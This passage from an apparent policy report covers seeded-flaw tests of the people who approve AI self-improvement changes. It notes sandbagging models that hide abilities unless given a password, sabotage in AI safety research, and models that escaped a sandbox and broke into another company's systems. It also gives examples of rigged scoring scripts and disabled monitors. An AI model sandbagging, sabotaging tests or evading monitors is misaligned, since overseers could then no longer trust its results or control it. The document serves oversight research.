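None of these proposals includes a test of whether approvers understand what they approve. Interviews and whistleblowers come closest, but they work best when somebody knows about a violation and either reports it or lies unconvincingly. An approver who skims may sincerely believe that she reviews changes well, in which case neither she nor her colleagues would have anything to report. Baker and colleagues acknowledged a more general version of this problem, which is that states could verify that everyone obeys a technical rule and still need to analyze separately whether the rule achieves its purpose.

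The proposals would still be useful alongside seeded-flaw tests. If chip records showed a large training run that matched no entry in the approval records, inspectors would have found a self-improvement step that nobody approved. But the six layers cover only computing on the scale of thousands of chips for several months, and an agent can rewrite a safety test with far less computing.

Baker and colleagues also suggested that an agreement could define a failure to cooperate as a procedural violation, whether or not inspectors ever prove a substantive one. Under such a rule, a developer that blocked test items would breach the agreement, and inspectors would not have to show that its approvers were careless.

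### Who would do the inspecting

On-site international inspectors would follow the model of the OPCW. They would be independent of the developer and its government, and their scores would carry the most weight abroad. But they would be unfamiliar with the code, and staff would know when they were on site, which would weaken a test that relies on surprise. They would need a permanent way to put seeded flaws into the queue between visits. Scher and Thiergart expected governments to find it politically difficult to let foreigners monitor their computing, and a queue of unreleased changes to training code is much more sensitive than a count of chips.

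A second arrangement would leave the testing to national authorities, with international auditors checking their work. IDAIS proposed something similar, an international audit of each country's regulations. Parts of the national systems this would need are beginning to appear. Charnock and colleagues cite an Illinois law that makes large developers hire a third party every year to audit their compliance, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* sought expert advice for a workshop on evaluators who work inside AI companies. In Washington, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The pledges are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish.

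On 24 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, a group of civil-society organisations called for firmer oversight. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) complains that companies now "set, measure, and judge their own limits" on self-improvement. The signatories want governments to agree on a common threshold that independent bodies verify, and to give an independent authority the power to enforce the rules, including for models that a company uses only internally. They also want auditors, rather than companies, to decide the scope of tests. This matters for seeded-flaw tests because a developer that controls the scope could steer inspectors towards its most careful approvers. The statement does not cover how to judge human approval.

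National testing is weak because a government may want its own companies to do well. International auditors who see only the national authority's paperwork are in the same position as an inspector with nothing but an approval log, so they would need to plant at least a few flaws of their own. Suppose a national authority reports a catch rate of 80%, and the auditors then plant ten flaws of similar difficulty and approvers catch only three. If the true rate were 80%, approvers would catch three or fewer less than once in a thousand such tests, so either the national flaws were too easy or somebody had warned the approvers. Ten flaws is few enough that a government might tolerate the test.

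Resident evaluators, who work inside the developer for months at a time, know far better than visiting inspectors what an ordinary change looks like. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI behaviour, argues for placing outsiders inside developers in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), because many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. This argument applies especially to approval, which testing a finished model would not reveal.

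Outside inspectors have little experience with this kind of access so far. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. The exercise resembled a seeded-flaw test with software in place of the human approver. That summer, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a restricted environment and broken into another company's systems. They could not query the model involved, and they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

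In September, after the heads of several AI companies had called for embedded evaluators, more than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for the same access as a company's own highly privileged employees, protection from retaliation, and several evaluating organisations with different expertise. They also said that no AI company should own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its payment depend on its findings. Evaluators, in turn, should be open about their methods and findings, with only limited and temporary redactions.

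Most of these conditions would suit seeded-flaw tests, but the one on openness needs a small change, because an evaluator can't disclose which changes carry flaws, even to the company's board, until the approvers have decided on them. The letter also does not include a right to plant flaws. Employee-level access might make it technically possible to submit a flawed change, but doing so without permission would look very much like sabotage, so the agreement would have to authorise it explicitly.

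OpenAI's first pilots suggest how much of this access a company will give voluntarily. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six of its people to spend four months at OpenAI under "scoped rules of access", with the right to explain publicly what limits they worked under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that AI safety researchers said the programme fell far short of the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

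Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. This delay is sensible for a security hole but would be a mistake for a catch rate, because a developer could use the time to coach its approvers, ask for another test and publish only the better score.

Who pays the evaluators also matters. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the Forum's member organisations have close ties to the AI industry through their funders and through people who move between the two. Its sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), objects that the employment check in the Forum's detailed standard misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard can't deal with an evaluator's hope of being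 invited back.

Evaluators' dependence on invitations is especially troubling for seeded flaws, because an evaluator who wanted to be invited back could plant easy ones, and nobody could tell from the score. As Bak-Coleman noted, the practice of embedding evaluators borrows from resident inspectors at nuclear power stations. In the United States, however, those inspectors work for the regulator.

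The most promising arrangement probably combines resident inspectors with others who have never met the approvers. The inspectorate would employ the residents and rotate them between developers, so that they would not depend on any company for their next invitation. National law would give them a right of entry. The other inspectors would choose the dates and check that the flaws were hard enough.

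### Sovereignty, cost and delay

Governments have reason to refuse this access because it would let foreign officials put defects into a country's most valuable AI systems, and a hostile inspector might leave one there. Planted flaws might also provide cover for real sabotage, since an employee caught making a bad change could hope others would mistake it for a test.

An agreement could reduce this danger, though not remove it entirely. Baker and colleagues, who warned that verification could expose secrets and concentrate power, suggested requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. The same rule could apply to planting flaws. One inspector from the developer's own country and one from elsewhere would both have to authorise each flaw, and the developer's systems would block any listed change from taking effect, even if the approver accepted it. Reciprocity might also help,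 because the United States would see as much of China's approvals as China saw of American ones, and a government that fears its rival is cutting corners has some reason to want that.

Companies will worry more about secrets and bad publicity. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report while preparing to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. A poor catch rate could be expensive for such a company. Managed access would build on the limits that Charnock and colleagues suggest for protecting secrets: supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, restricting what they take off site and making them wait before joining a competitor.

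The cost looks modest. If an expert needs three days to write, plant and mark one flaw, and inspectors plant 50 a quarter at one developer, the work takes 150 days a quarter, or a little over two full-time people. At an approval point that handles 2,000 changes a quarter, 50 more would add 2.5% to the approvers' reading. These figures are illustrative, and a subtle flaw in training code could easily take ten days. Finding people who can write such flaws and don't work for an AI company may be harder than paying them. Charnock and colleagues propose standard contracts and dedicated company liaisons to save both sides time.

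Delay is a more serious objection, although most of it would come from the approval rule, not the test. If agents produce changes faster than people can read them, a developer that takes approval seriously will have to slow down, hire more approvers or let fewer changes through, and a rival that doesn't will get ahead. Ginns and colleagues try to limit the delay by letting routine work run at full speed. AI Safety Connect's signatories would presumably accept some delay, since they want governments to limit recursive self-improvement until developers can do it safely. This reply won't persuade anyone who thinks the risks are small, but their disagreement is with the red line itself.

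*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, an essay in the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, makes a different objection. It concedes that society relies mostly on faith in the leading developers for AI automation to go well, but opposes safety standards for now because of doubts that policymakers could design them. Those doubts are reasonable for a pass mark, which nobody yet knows how to set. They are weaker for the declaration and the count, which only require a developer to write down who approves what and how often. Governments could ask for those two first and learn a fair amount before any inspector planted a flaw.

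## Writing, planting and removing the flaws

Suppose an AI agent proposes to tidy up the script that scores a safety test. The test sends a model 1,000 dangerous requests and measures how often it refuses. In one run, the model refuses 700, answers 100 and returns nothing for the other 200 because the connection times out. The script should ignore the timeouts, which gives a refusal rate of 700/800, or 87.5%. Before the change reaches an approver, an inspector alters the script so that a blank reply counts as a refusal. The rate rises to 900/1,000, or 90%. If the developer requires 90% before it releases a model, this model now passes.

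The inspectorate would have to check that each planted flaw is real, grade its difficulty, seal the answer key, hide the flawed change among others and stop it from taking effect. Most of this procedure is inferred from software testing, experiments with planted bugs and one case in which researchers planted flaws without permission.

### Kinds of flaw worth planting

The altered script is one kind of flaw, a test that no longer measures what it is supposed to measure. Inspectors would also want several other kinds, because an approver who reads scoring code carefully may never open a training dataset.

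| Kind of flaw | Example | How the author could prove it is real |
|---|---|---|
| A test that no longer measures what it claims | Blank replies count as refusals | Score the same saved replies with both versions |
| Contaminated training data | Answers to a safety test end up in the training set | Point to the copied records |
| A disabled safeguard | A monitor stops checking one group of agents | Replay an action that the old monitor flagged |
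| An undisclosed gain in capability | A "speed-up" also makes a model much better at hacking | Test the model before and after the change |
| A false summary of results | The summary reports no failures, but the results file has two | Compare the summary with the file |

The proof matters because a flaw that does nothing isn't a fair test. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, required similar proof in a contest to detect models that hide their abilities. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed unless they received a password, and another team tried to identify which ones. A model counted as underperforming only if the password raised its score on at least one task by a statistically significant margin of ten percentage points or more. An inspectorate could similarly require each seeded flaw to change a result by some minimum amount.

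The harmless models in the contest had odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. In the first phase, the searchers flagged all three harmless models and missed a model that was hiding its abilities. Inspectors should likewise include some changes that look strange but are sound, so that an approver who rejects anything unfamiliar gets a high false-alarm rate.

Contaminated data is a fair test only if approvers can normally open the data. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an earlier contest in which teams searched for a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. Several teams found it by relying heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed. If approvers at a developer can't see the data, a missed flaw is evidence of a badly designed approval point, not a careless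 approver.

An undisclosed gain in capability is probably the hardest flaw to plant, because somebody would have to train a model that really had the extra ability, and inspectors should not be making models more dangerous. An easier version would be to leave one worrying test result out of the written case for a new model.

### Whether planted flaws are as hard to find as real ones

Programmers were already discussing planted errors in the 1970s. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, credits the idea to H. D. Mills and compares it to the way biologists count fish. They catch some fish, tag them and put them back, and the share of tagged fish in the next catch gives an estimate of the whole population. With software, someone plants *t* errors in a program that has an unknown number *n* of real ones. A debugger then finds *s* errors, of which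 *c* are planted. If planted and real errors are equally easy to find, the debugger should find about the same share of each:

c / t ≈ (s − c) / n, so n ≈ t(s − c) / c.

In an example adapted from the report, a program has 80 real errors and 20 planted ones. The debugger finds 25 errors, six of them planted, which gives an estimate of 20 × 19 / 6, or about 63 real errors. If five of the 25 had been planted, the estimate would have been 80, and with four it would have been 105. So the method is rather imprecise with small numbers even when its main assumption holds.

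An inspector who uses a catch rate to predict how approvers would deal with real flaws assumes that seeded flaws are as hard to catch as real ones. Suppose approvers catch 80% of seeded flaws but only 40% of real ones, which are subtler. If 50 real flaws reach the approvers in a year, the inspector would expect them to miss about 10, but they would miss about 30.

The 1977 report acknowledged that equal difficulty "may not reflect the facts of life in computerland". *An Experimental Evaluation of Simple Methods for Seeding Program Errors* (Knight and Ammann, 1985) appears to report the experiment that *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* later summarised. The experimenters took 17 programs that different people had written to do the same job, and made 408 versions with one planted error each. They measured difficulty by how long a version ran on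 average before it failed. Both planted and real errors could be extremely hard to find, which gave some support to the idea that the two are comparable overall. But errors of the same type varied widely in difficulty, and a planted error occasionally corrected a real one.

Later studies disagree about whether planted or real bugs are harder to find. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022), a study of automated bug-finding tools, found that planted bugs were significantly easier to discover. The planting software put each bug on a path through the program that it could already reach, and these paths tended to be near code that was easy to test.

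*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) found a similar gap when 12 AI models reviewed hardware designs. On the same 42 designs, the models missed 5.6% of real bugs (28 of 504) but only 1.8% of planted ones (9 of 504). The planted bugs were single changes, such as a swapped operator, while most of the real ones came from AI-written code. Mahmud attributes the gap to an AI's genuine mistakes sitting inside code that the AI generated to look right. This is worrying for approvers because they mostly review AI-written changes.

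OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite with human reviewers. OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, and people found these harder to spot than a set of naturally occurring bugs. But a person had already caught each of the natural bugs once, so the comparison left out any that everybody had missed. The contractors also had access to an AI critic and were asked to check that it missed each inserted bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs noticeably subtler.

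So planted flaws can be easier or harder to catch than real ones, depending on how they are made. None of these studies tested people who approve changes to frontier AI systems, so an inspectorate would itself have to measure the difference in difficulty.

Each seeded flaw could first go through the developer's own automated checks. A real flaw reaches the approver only if it gets past the AI reviewer and the standard tests. If a seeded flaw skips these checks, it may be one that the approver would normally never see, which would make the catch rate look better than it should.

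### Grading difficulty

Pilot reviewers would try to find each flaw before any approver saw it. They should know the kind of code involved but not work with the approvers, so resident inspectors who had no part in writing the flaw would suit the role. They should have about as much time as an approver gets and see the flaw mixed in with sound changes. Otherwise they would search harder than approvers do, and flaws that are hard to catch would look easy.

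The grades could only be rough. If four of eight pilot reviewers catch the altered scoring script, the share of all such reviewers who would catch it could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 84%. Eight reviewers are therefore enough to sort flaws into a few broad bands, but not to rank them. McAleese and colleagues' reviewers took around 50 minutes per example. At that rate, eight people each reviewing 50 flaws a quarter would need about 330 hours in total, or roughly 42 working days, plus the time to write the flaws.

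The difficulty bands would help because a single catch rate can mislead when real flaws are harder or easier than the seeded ones. Suppose approvers catch nine of ten easy seeded flaws, five of ten medium ones and one of ten hard ones. Their overall catch rate is 50%. If the real flaws at that approval point are 20% medium and 80% hard, the expected catch rate for them is only 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10%, or 18%. Two of the models in the Air Force report also sorted errors into categories of difficulty.

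Nobody knows the true mix of bands. Inspectors could estimate it by giving pilot reviewers old bugs from the developer's records. They could also reuse some of those bugs as seeded flaws, which would probably be more realistic than inventing every flaw. But the records contain only bugs that somebody eventually found, and they may contain no deliberate sabotage by an AI. Reporting a separate catch rate for each band would therefore be safer than combining the rates using a guess about the mix.

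### Who should write the flaws

A good author of seeded flaws knows the system well, doesn't care whether the developer passes, and learns as few secrets as possible, but nobody is ideal on all three counts.

| Author | Knowledge of the system | Independence | Exposure of secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Very good | Poor | None |
| A national institute | Fair | Moderate, since it may favour its own country's companies | Stays within the country |
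| The inspectorate | Fair, better with resident inspectors | Good | Some foreign officials see the code |
| A rival state's experts | Poor without access | Independent of the developer, but may want it to fail | Severe |
| An AI generator | Good if it can read the code | Depends on who built it and who runs it | Small if it stays on the developer's machines |

The developer would write the most convincing flaws but has the strongest reason to make them easy to catch. A rival's experts would want them to be hard to catch, but few governments would show those experts unreleased training code. The experts could instead write a general recipe, such as "count missing results as passes", and a resident inspector could fit it to the developer's scripts. The rival would then have some assurance that not all the flaws were easy to catch.

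AI can already do much of the drafting. The instructions in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) tell an AI agent to break a program by removing code and then to remove the tests that would reveal the damage. The agent must also save the bug as a separate file and list the tests that expose it, which provides much of the answer key. Flaws that consist of missing code may be too crude to test an experienced approver. *Round-Trip Mutation Testing* (2026) presents a method that may produce more natural ones. An AI model describes what a program is meant to do, alters the description, and writes new code to match. This code should be consistent with itself but do the wrong thing, as if a programmer had misunderstood the task.

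If the AI model that generates the flaws also writes the developer's ordinary changes or helps approvers review them, it may recognise its own flaws or share blind spots with the tools meant to catch them. A model that is very good at subtle sabotage would also be dangerous if someone stole it. Scher and Thiergart discuss secure hardware that runs only code both sides have approved and hides each side's data from the other. A generator could run on such hardware, although they warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a determined state.

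One of the inspectorate's resident inspectors is probably the best person to write the flaws, using an AI generator for first drafts. But she should not also plant them and mark the results.

### Splitting the work

The OPCW has one laboratory prepare its proficiency tests and another mark them. For seeded flaws, it would make sense to divide the work among three parties. A resident inspector would write the altered scoring script, a national institute would put it in the queue, and inspectors from other countries who have never met the approvers would score the response.

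Some evidence supports having different people write the flaws and score the responses. McAleese and colleagues' contractors typically gave critiques they had written themselves higher ratings than independent raters did. A writer who is proud of a subtle flaw might also be reluctant to accept that an approver had found it.

The split makes leaks more likely because it involves more people. If four people know the answers and each has a 2% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is about 8%. With twelve people, it is about 22%. The inspectorate should therefore limit what each party knows during the test. The writer would know what is wrong with the script but not when it will enter the queue. The institute would know which change is the test but not what is wrong with it. The scorers would see nothing until the approver had decided.

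Even half of this information would help an approver cheat. An approver who knew that a change was a test would read it very carefully, and one who knew about the blank replies could simply search for them. Taylor and colleagues ran a trial round first, partly to check whether information could leak between their teams. An inspectorate should do the same with a few flaws that don't count towards any score.

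### Sealing the answer key

The developer needs to know that inspectors didn't rewrite the answer key after seeing the approver's decisions, and other governments need to know that they didn't do so to help the developer. A cryptographic commitment can reassure both. Before the test, the inspectorate runs the key through a hash function, which turns any document into a short fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint. After the test, it gives the key to the developer, which checks that the key's fingerprint matches the published one.

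The worked example of ten changes shows how this would go. Say the four flawed changes were numbers 2, 5, 7 and 10. The approver missed number 7 and wrongly rejected number 6, which was sound. The inspector writes the key as a row of ten digits, with a 1 for each flawed change:

0100101001

There are only 210 ways to choose four changes out of ten. If the inspector published a fingerprint of the key alone, the developer could compute all 210 fingerprints in an instant and see which one matched. She therefore adds a secret random number, called a salt, to the front. With the salt 7316, the number becomes

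73160100101001.

A toy fingerprint is the remainder after dividing a number made from the salt and the key by 9,973. Here the remainder is 2306. The inspector publishes 2306 and keeps the salt and the key secret. Once the approver has decided, the inspector gives both to the developer, which repeats the division and also gets 2306.

Suppose an inspector wants to give the approver a perfect score and falsely claims that one of the four flawed changes was number 6 rather than number 7. The false key is 0100110001. With the same salt, its remainder is 1333, which doesn't match the original fingerprint, so the lie is detected.

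The toy version is easy to cheat, because the false key also gives 2306 if the salt is 7439 instead of 7316. A real system would use a function such as SHA-256, which produces a 64-character fingerprint and was designed to make it infeasible to find two documents with the same fingerprint. The salt would be long enough that nobody could guess it by trying every possibility.

A real key would also contain more information than ten digits. For the altered script, it would include a fingerprint of the exact file, an explanation of the flaw, the proof that it raises the refusal rate from 87.5% to 90%, the difficulty band, and what counts as catching it. McAleese and colleagues' contractors similarly wrote an explanation of each bug, as if they had caught it in code review.

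Publishing a key's fingerprint just before each test would warn approvers that a test was coming. The inspectorate could avoid this by publishing a fingerprint every working day, using an empty key on days without a test. It would also have to show the developer every key eventually, because otherwise it could seal several versions and reveal only the one it preferred.

The inspectorate would keep one sealed copy of the key and salt, and a second custodian, such as the national institute, would keep another. Losing one copy of the salt would then not ruin the test, and an officer on call could open the key in an emergency. Because the key describes the developer's code, only the developer, the scorers and any dispute panel should see it in full. Other governments would see the fingerprint, and zero-knowledge proofs might let them check more without reading the key.

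The sealed key would also make it harder to pass off real sabotage as a test, because the duty officer could check whether the key listed a suspicious change. But a commitment shows only that nobody altered the key. Someone could still have leaked it, or the flaws could be poor.

### Stopping a flaw that the approver misses

SFU's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, a university course page, quotes a standard guide's warning that planting faults in software "involves the obvious risk of leaving them there". If a flaw planted in the scoring script were left there, the developer would release models based on a broken safety test.

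Before planting the script, the institute would have to make sure the script looked like any other change in the queue, with a believable author, history and summary. McAleese and colleagues trained AI models to guess whether someone had tampered with a piece of code, and small models struggled. Inspectors could run a similar check and discard any change that is recognisable as planted for reasons unrelated to the flaw.

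Suppose the approver then accepts the script. Her screen shows it as approved, but the software that applies approved changes first checks each one against a locked list of test items. It finds the script on the list, holds it and alerts the duty officer. An inspector and a member of the developer's staff confirm that the script has not taken effect, delete it and tell the approver what happened. The developer still wants the AI agent's original, sound version of the script, but somebody would have to review that version separately because the approver accepted a different file.

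If the approver catches the flaw, she may suspect sabotage and call the security team, which is the right reaction. The duty officer should then quietly tell the head of security that it was a test, before anyone spends days looking for a culprit.

The block has to be very reliable. With 50 flaws a quarter and a catch rate of 70%, approvers would accept 60 seeded flaws a year. If the block failed once in 100 attempts, the chance of at least one escape in a year would be about 45%. A second block that also failed once in 100, independently of the first, would reduce the chance to about 0.6%. Two blocks on the same computer system are unlikely to be fully independent, so it would help to run the second on separate machines. If either block stops working, no changes should take effect until it is working again.

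Blocking the original file may not be enough, because at a company where thousands of AI agents work at once, an agent could copy the altered script into its own project before the approver opened it. The developer would have to stop agents from reading pending test items, or search for copies afterwards. Inspectors should also avoid flaws that would do serious harm if they escaped for an hour. For example, inspectors testing whether an approver notices a disabled safeguard could keep a second copy of the safeguard running throughout.

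### The Linux kernel patch study

In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tried something similar on the people who maintain the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. They wanted to learn whether someone could get a vulnerability past reviewers by hiding it in a small patch that looked helpful. They called such a patch a "hypocrite commit".

In *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*, Wu and Lu (2020) described a plan to find three minor bugs in Linux and email the maintainers fixes of fewer than five lines, each of which would also introduce a more serious bug. As soon as a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, the researchers would reveal the problem, ask the maintainer not to apply the patch and supply a correct fix. They had no technical means of stopping a maintainer from applying a flawed patch, so the experiment's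 safety depended on maintainers replying before they accepted a patch and on the researchers answering in time.

The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board investigated the following spring and traced five patches submitted under two false names (Mason, Rostedt and colleagues, 2021, *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*). The researchers said that one was a genuine fix, unrelated to the study. The board found that three others were invalid and that maintainers had recognised this. The fifth was meant to be flawed, but its author had misunderstood how that part of the kernel worked and had written a valid patch. A maintainer accepted it before the researchers asked about it. If it had been as flawed as they intended, a bug would have been in the kernel's code before they raised any concern.

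The maintainers had not agreed to this. In *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), the University of Minnesota researchers explained that they hadn't asked permission because maintainers would then have been "on the lookout". One maintainer spent time teaching someone who seemed to be a junior programmer, but who knew the patch was bad, how to correct it.

Security researchers complained to the conference that had accepted the paper in a letter titled *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*. Wu and Lu applied to their university's ethics board only after the criticism began, and the board decided that the study was not research on human subjects. The conference let the paper stand at first, but later changed its position on the ethics. *IEEE S&P’21 Program Committee Statement Regarding The “Hypocrite Commits” Paper* (2021) criticised the deception, the lack of any debriefing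 and the risk of putting bugs into critical software. The committee thought that a controlled experiment on a simulated project would have been at least as informative and much less risky. It also found that the university's ethics board had not received enough detail.

In April 2021, members of the same research group sent a batch of poor patches from a different project. Many maintainers assumed this was another trick. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, asked the community to stop accepting the university's patches and began a review of its earlier ones. Kernel developers rechecked 435 contributions. They judged 349 to be correct and 39 to need fixing, and most of the rest had already been fixed or no longer mattered. The researchers withdrew their paper. Their department called the project "inappropriately designed" in the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science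 & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021).

A handful of small patches led to a review of several hundred, because maintainers no longer knew which ones to trust. An AI developer could have the same problem on a larger scale if its staff discovered secret test items that nobody had authorised.

The Linux kernel's *Researcher Guidelines* now require researchers to have the explicit agreement of any developer they experiment on, and state that developers have not consented to receiving intentionally flawed patches.

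Approvers could agree, when they take the job, that some of the changes they review will be tests, without learning which ones or when. Those who refuse could do other work. Readers of the Linux news site LWN debated a similar arrangement in the comments on *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021). One compared the UMN study to the fake phishing emails that employers send to see who clicks. Another replied that a senior manager authorises those exercises, and that employees have usually accepted them as a condition of using the company's systems. Approvers who know that tests exist may be a little more careful all the time, which would slightly inflate the catch rate but would also be a benefit of testing. The agreement should also entitle approvers to a prompt explanation after each test.

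### Settling disputes

It is unclear how many of the three bad Linux patches the maintainers caught. The advisory board concluded that maintainers had caught or ignored every invalid patch, and that the review process had worked. According to the conference committee, the maintainers rejected the three patches for various reasons "not necessarily related to the bugs themselves". Wu and Lu described a procedure for pointing out the bug themselves once a maintainer approved a patch. Depending on which account is right and what counts as a catch, the catch rate could be anywhere from zero to 100%.

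The answer key should prevent most such arguments by defining a catch in advance. To catch the flaw in the scoring script, the approver would have to mention the blank replies or the inflated refusal rate, and either block the change or ask for a correction. McAleese and colleagues found that people comparing critiques agreed with each other more often when they had a description of the bug.

Whether the approver gives the right reason also matters. Mahmud checked the explanations that AI reviewers gave when they correctly called a design buggy. Overall, 94% identified the real defect, but one model, Llama 3.3 70B, flagged 74% of the buggy designs and correctly explained the defect in only 41% of them. Counting every rejection as a catch would have nearly doubled that model's catch rate.

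Some disputes will be about whether a flaw was real. Mahmud originally had 120 designs thought to be buggy, but found that six worked correctly and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of all the bugs the reviewers had apparently missed. An approver should not lose marks for accepting a change that is actually fine.

A panel of three could decide these cases. The developer would nominate one member, the inspectorate another, and the two would agree on a technically qualified chair before the first test. The panel would see the change, the key and the approver's reasons, but not the approver's name. It would decide whether the flaw was real when the approver saw it, and whether the response met the definition of a catch. If the approver rejected the script for a different but real defect, the panel could record that separately. The rejection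 wouldn't show that she had noticed the blank replies, but calling it a false alarm would be unfair.

Developers will naturally dispute only the flaws their approvers missed. Suppose approvers catch 14 of 20 flaws, a catch rate of 70%. If the developer challenges the six misses and the panel rules three of them invalid, the rate rises to 14/17, or 82%. But some of the 14 caught flaws may have been just as doubtful. If the panel also checked those and ruled three invalid, the rate would be 11/14, or 79%. The panel should therefore check every flaw, caught or missed, and remove the invalid ones from the score.

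## How well people catch planted errors, alone and with AI help

No one seems to have published a catch rate for the people who approve changes at a frontier AI developer. But researchers have planted errors in AI-written code, AI safety research, medical papers, mammograms and luggage X-rays, and the people checking them caught between about a sixth and nearly nine in ten of the errors. The rate depends heavily on what the checkers are looking for and how often they expect to find it. The rate is also harder to interpret when an AI reviewer has read the work first.

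### People checking code and research

The experiment closest to an approver's job is probably one by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*. They asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly broken in two, and seeded in the other two with a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. They told participants in the instructions that code could pass the checks and still be wrong.

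In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not have exposed the mistake. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen it, because the balance should have been zero.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In four more cases they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. An approver only has to block a bad change, so the fairer figure for approvers is 32 of 71, or 45%. The share fixed ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

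In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the compulsory check, but what they did was often too general to help, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In five cases they produced output that exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant. After 34 of 43 misses, participants rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at four or five out of five. An inspector therefore could not replace the test by asking approvers how sure they are.

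Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. This may mean that people find more defects when they check for longer, but dealing with a defect also takes time.

Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. Participants then fixed 51% of hidden defects, up from 28%. They checked about as often as before, but their checks were better targeted. One explained that failing a task he thought he had passed made him suspect a trap. Approvers who get prompt feedback after each seeded flaw might improve in the same way, though some of the participants' gain may have come from practice.

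Whole research projects seem to be harder to check than short programs. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), 25 people performed 104 audits and fully identified 17% of the sabotage they encountered. For the best AI model, the figure was about 32%.

Professional developers did somewhat better on small programs. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 problems in 12 programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. Those working without AI help found a median of half the planted problems. Most of these problems were things like duplicated code or inaccurate documentation, and only a minority were faulty logic, so the result is weak evidence of how well developers would catch deliberate sabotage.

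### Journal reviewers and airport screeners

Medical journals have run similar experiments. In 1998, Fiona Godlee of the BMJ and two colleagues put eight errors into a paper that the journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who responded found a median of two errors. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none.

A later trial, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), tested whether training would help by randomly assigning 607 BMJ reviewers to one of two kinds of training or to none. Reviewers received up to three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors, and between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of peer review. On average they found about three of the nine major errors. The trained groups found more than the untrained one, but the advantage was gone six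 months later, according to a summary by ASAPbio, a non-profit that works on scientific publishing. A review of ten studies by Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, concluded that training may make reviewers slightly better at detecting errors.

These figures may slightly understate how well reviewers can catch errors. A journal reviewer who finds two serious errors can reasonably recommend rejection and stop reading, but the experimenters would still count the other six or seven as missed. Inspectors can avoid this problem by planting only one flaw in each change, as in the worked example with ten changes.

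Airport screeners have much higher catch rates. Many airports use threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, then shows a message that it was a test. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) found an average catch rate of 88% at one European airport. Earlier studies had found rates of about 80% to 90%. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

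Screeners have advantages over approvers. They look for a fairly fixed set of objects, practise all day and get frequent feedback, and some of their test images look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners judge 600 images, and estimated that 34% of the airport's test images had a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software projected the threat onto loose items in a tray and 8% when it used a bag.

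This matters for safety as well as scoring, because screeners could start to look for signs that an image was projected instead of looking for weapons. Approvers might also learn to recognise the inspectorate's style of flaw and pay less attention to everything else. An 88% catch rate on code would be impressive only if the planted changes looked real.

### Why people miss rare errors

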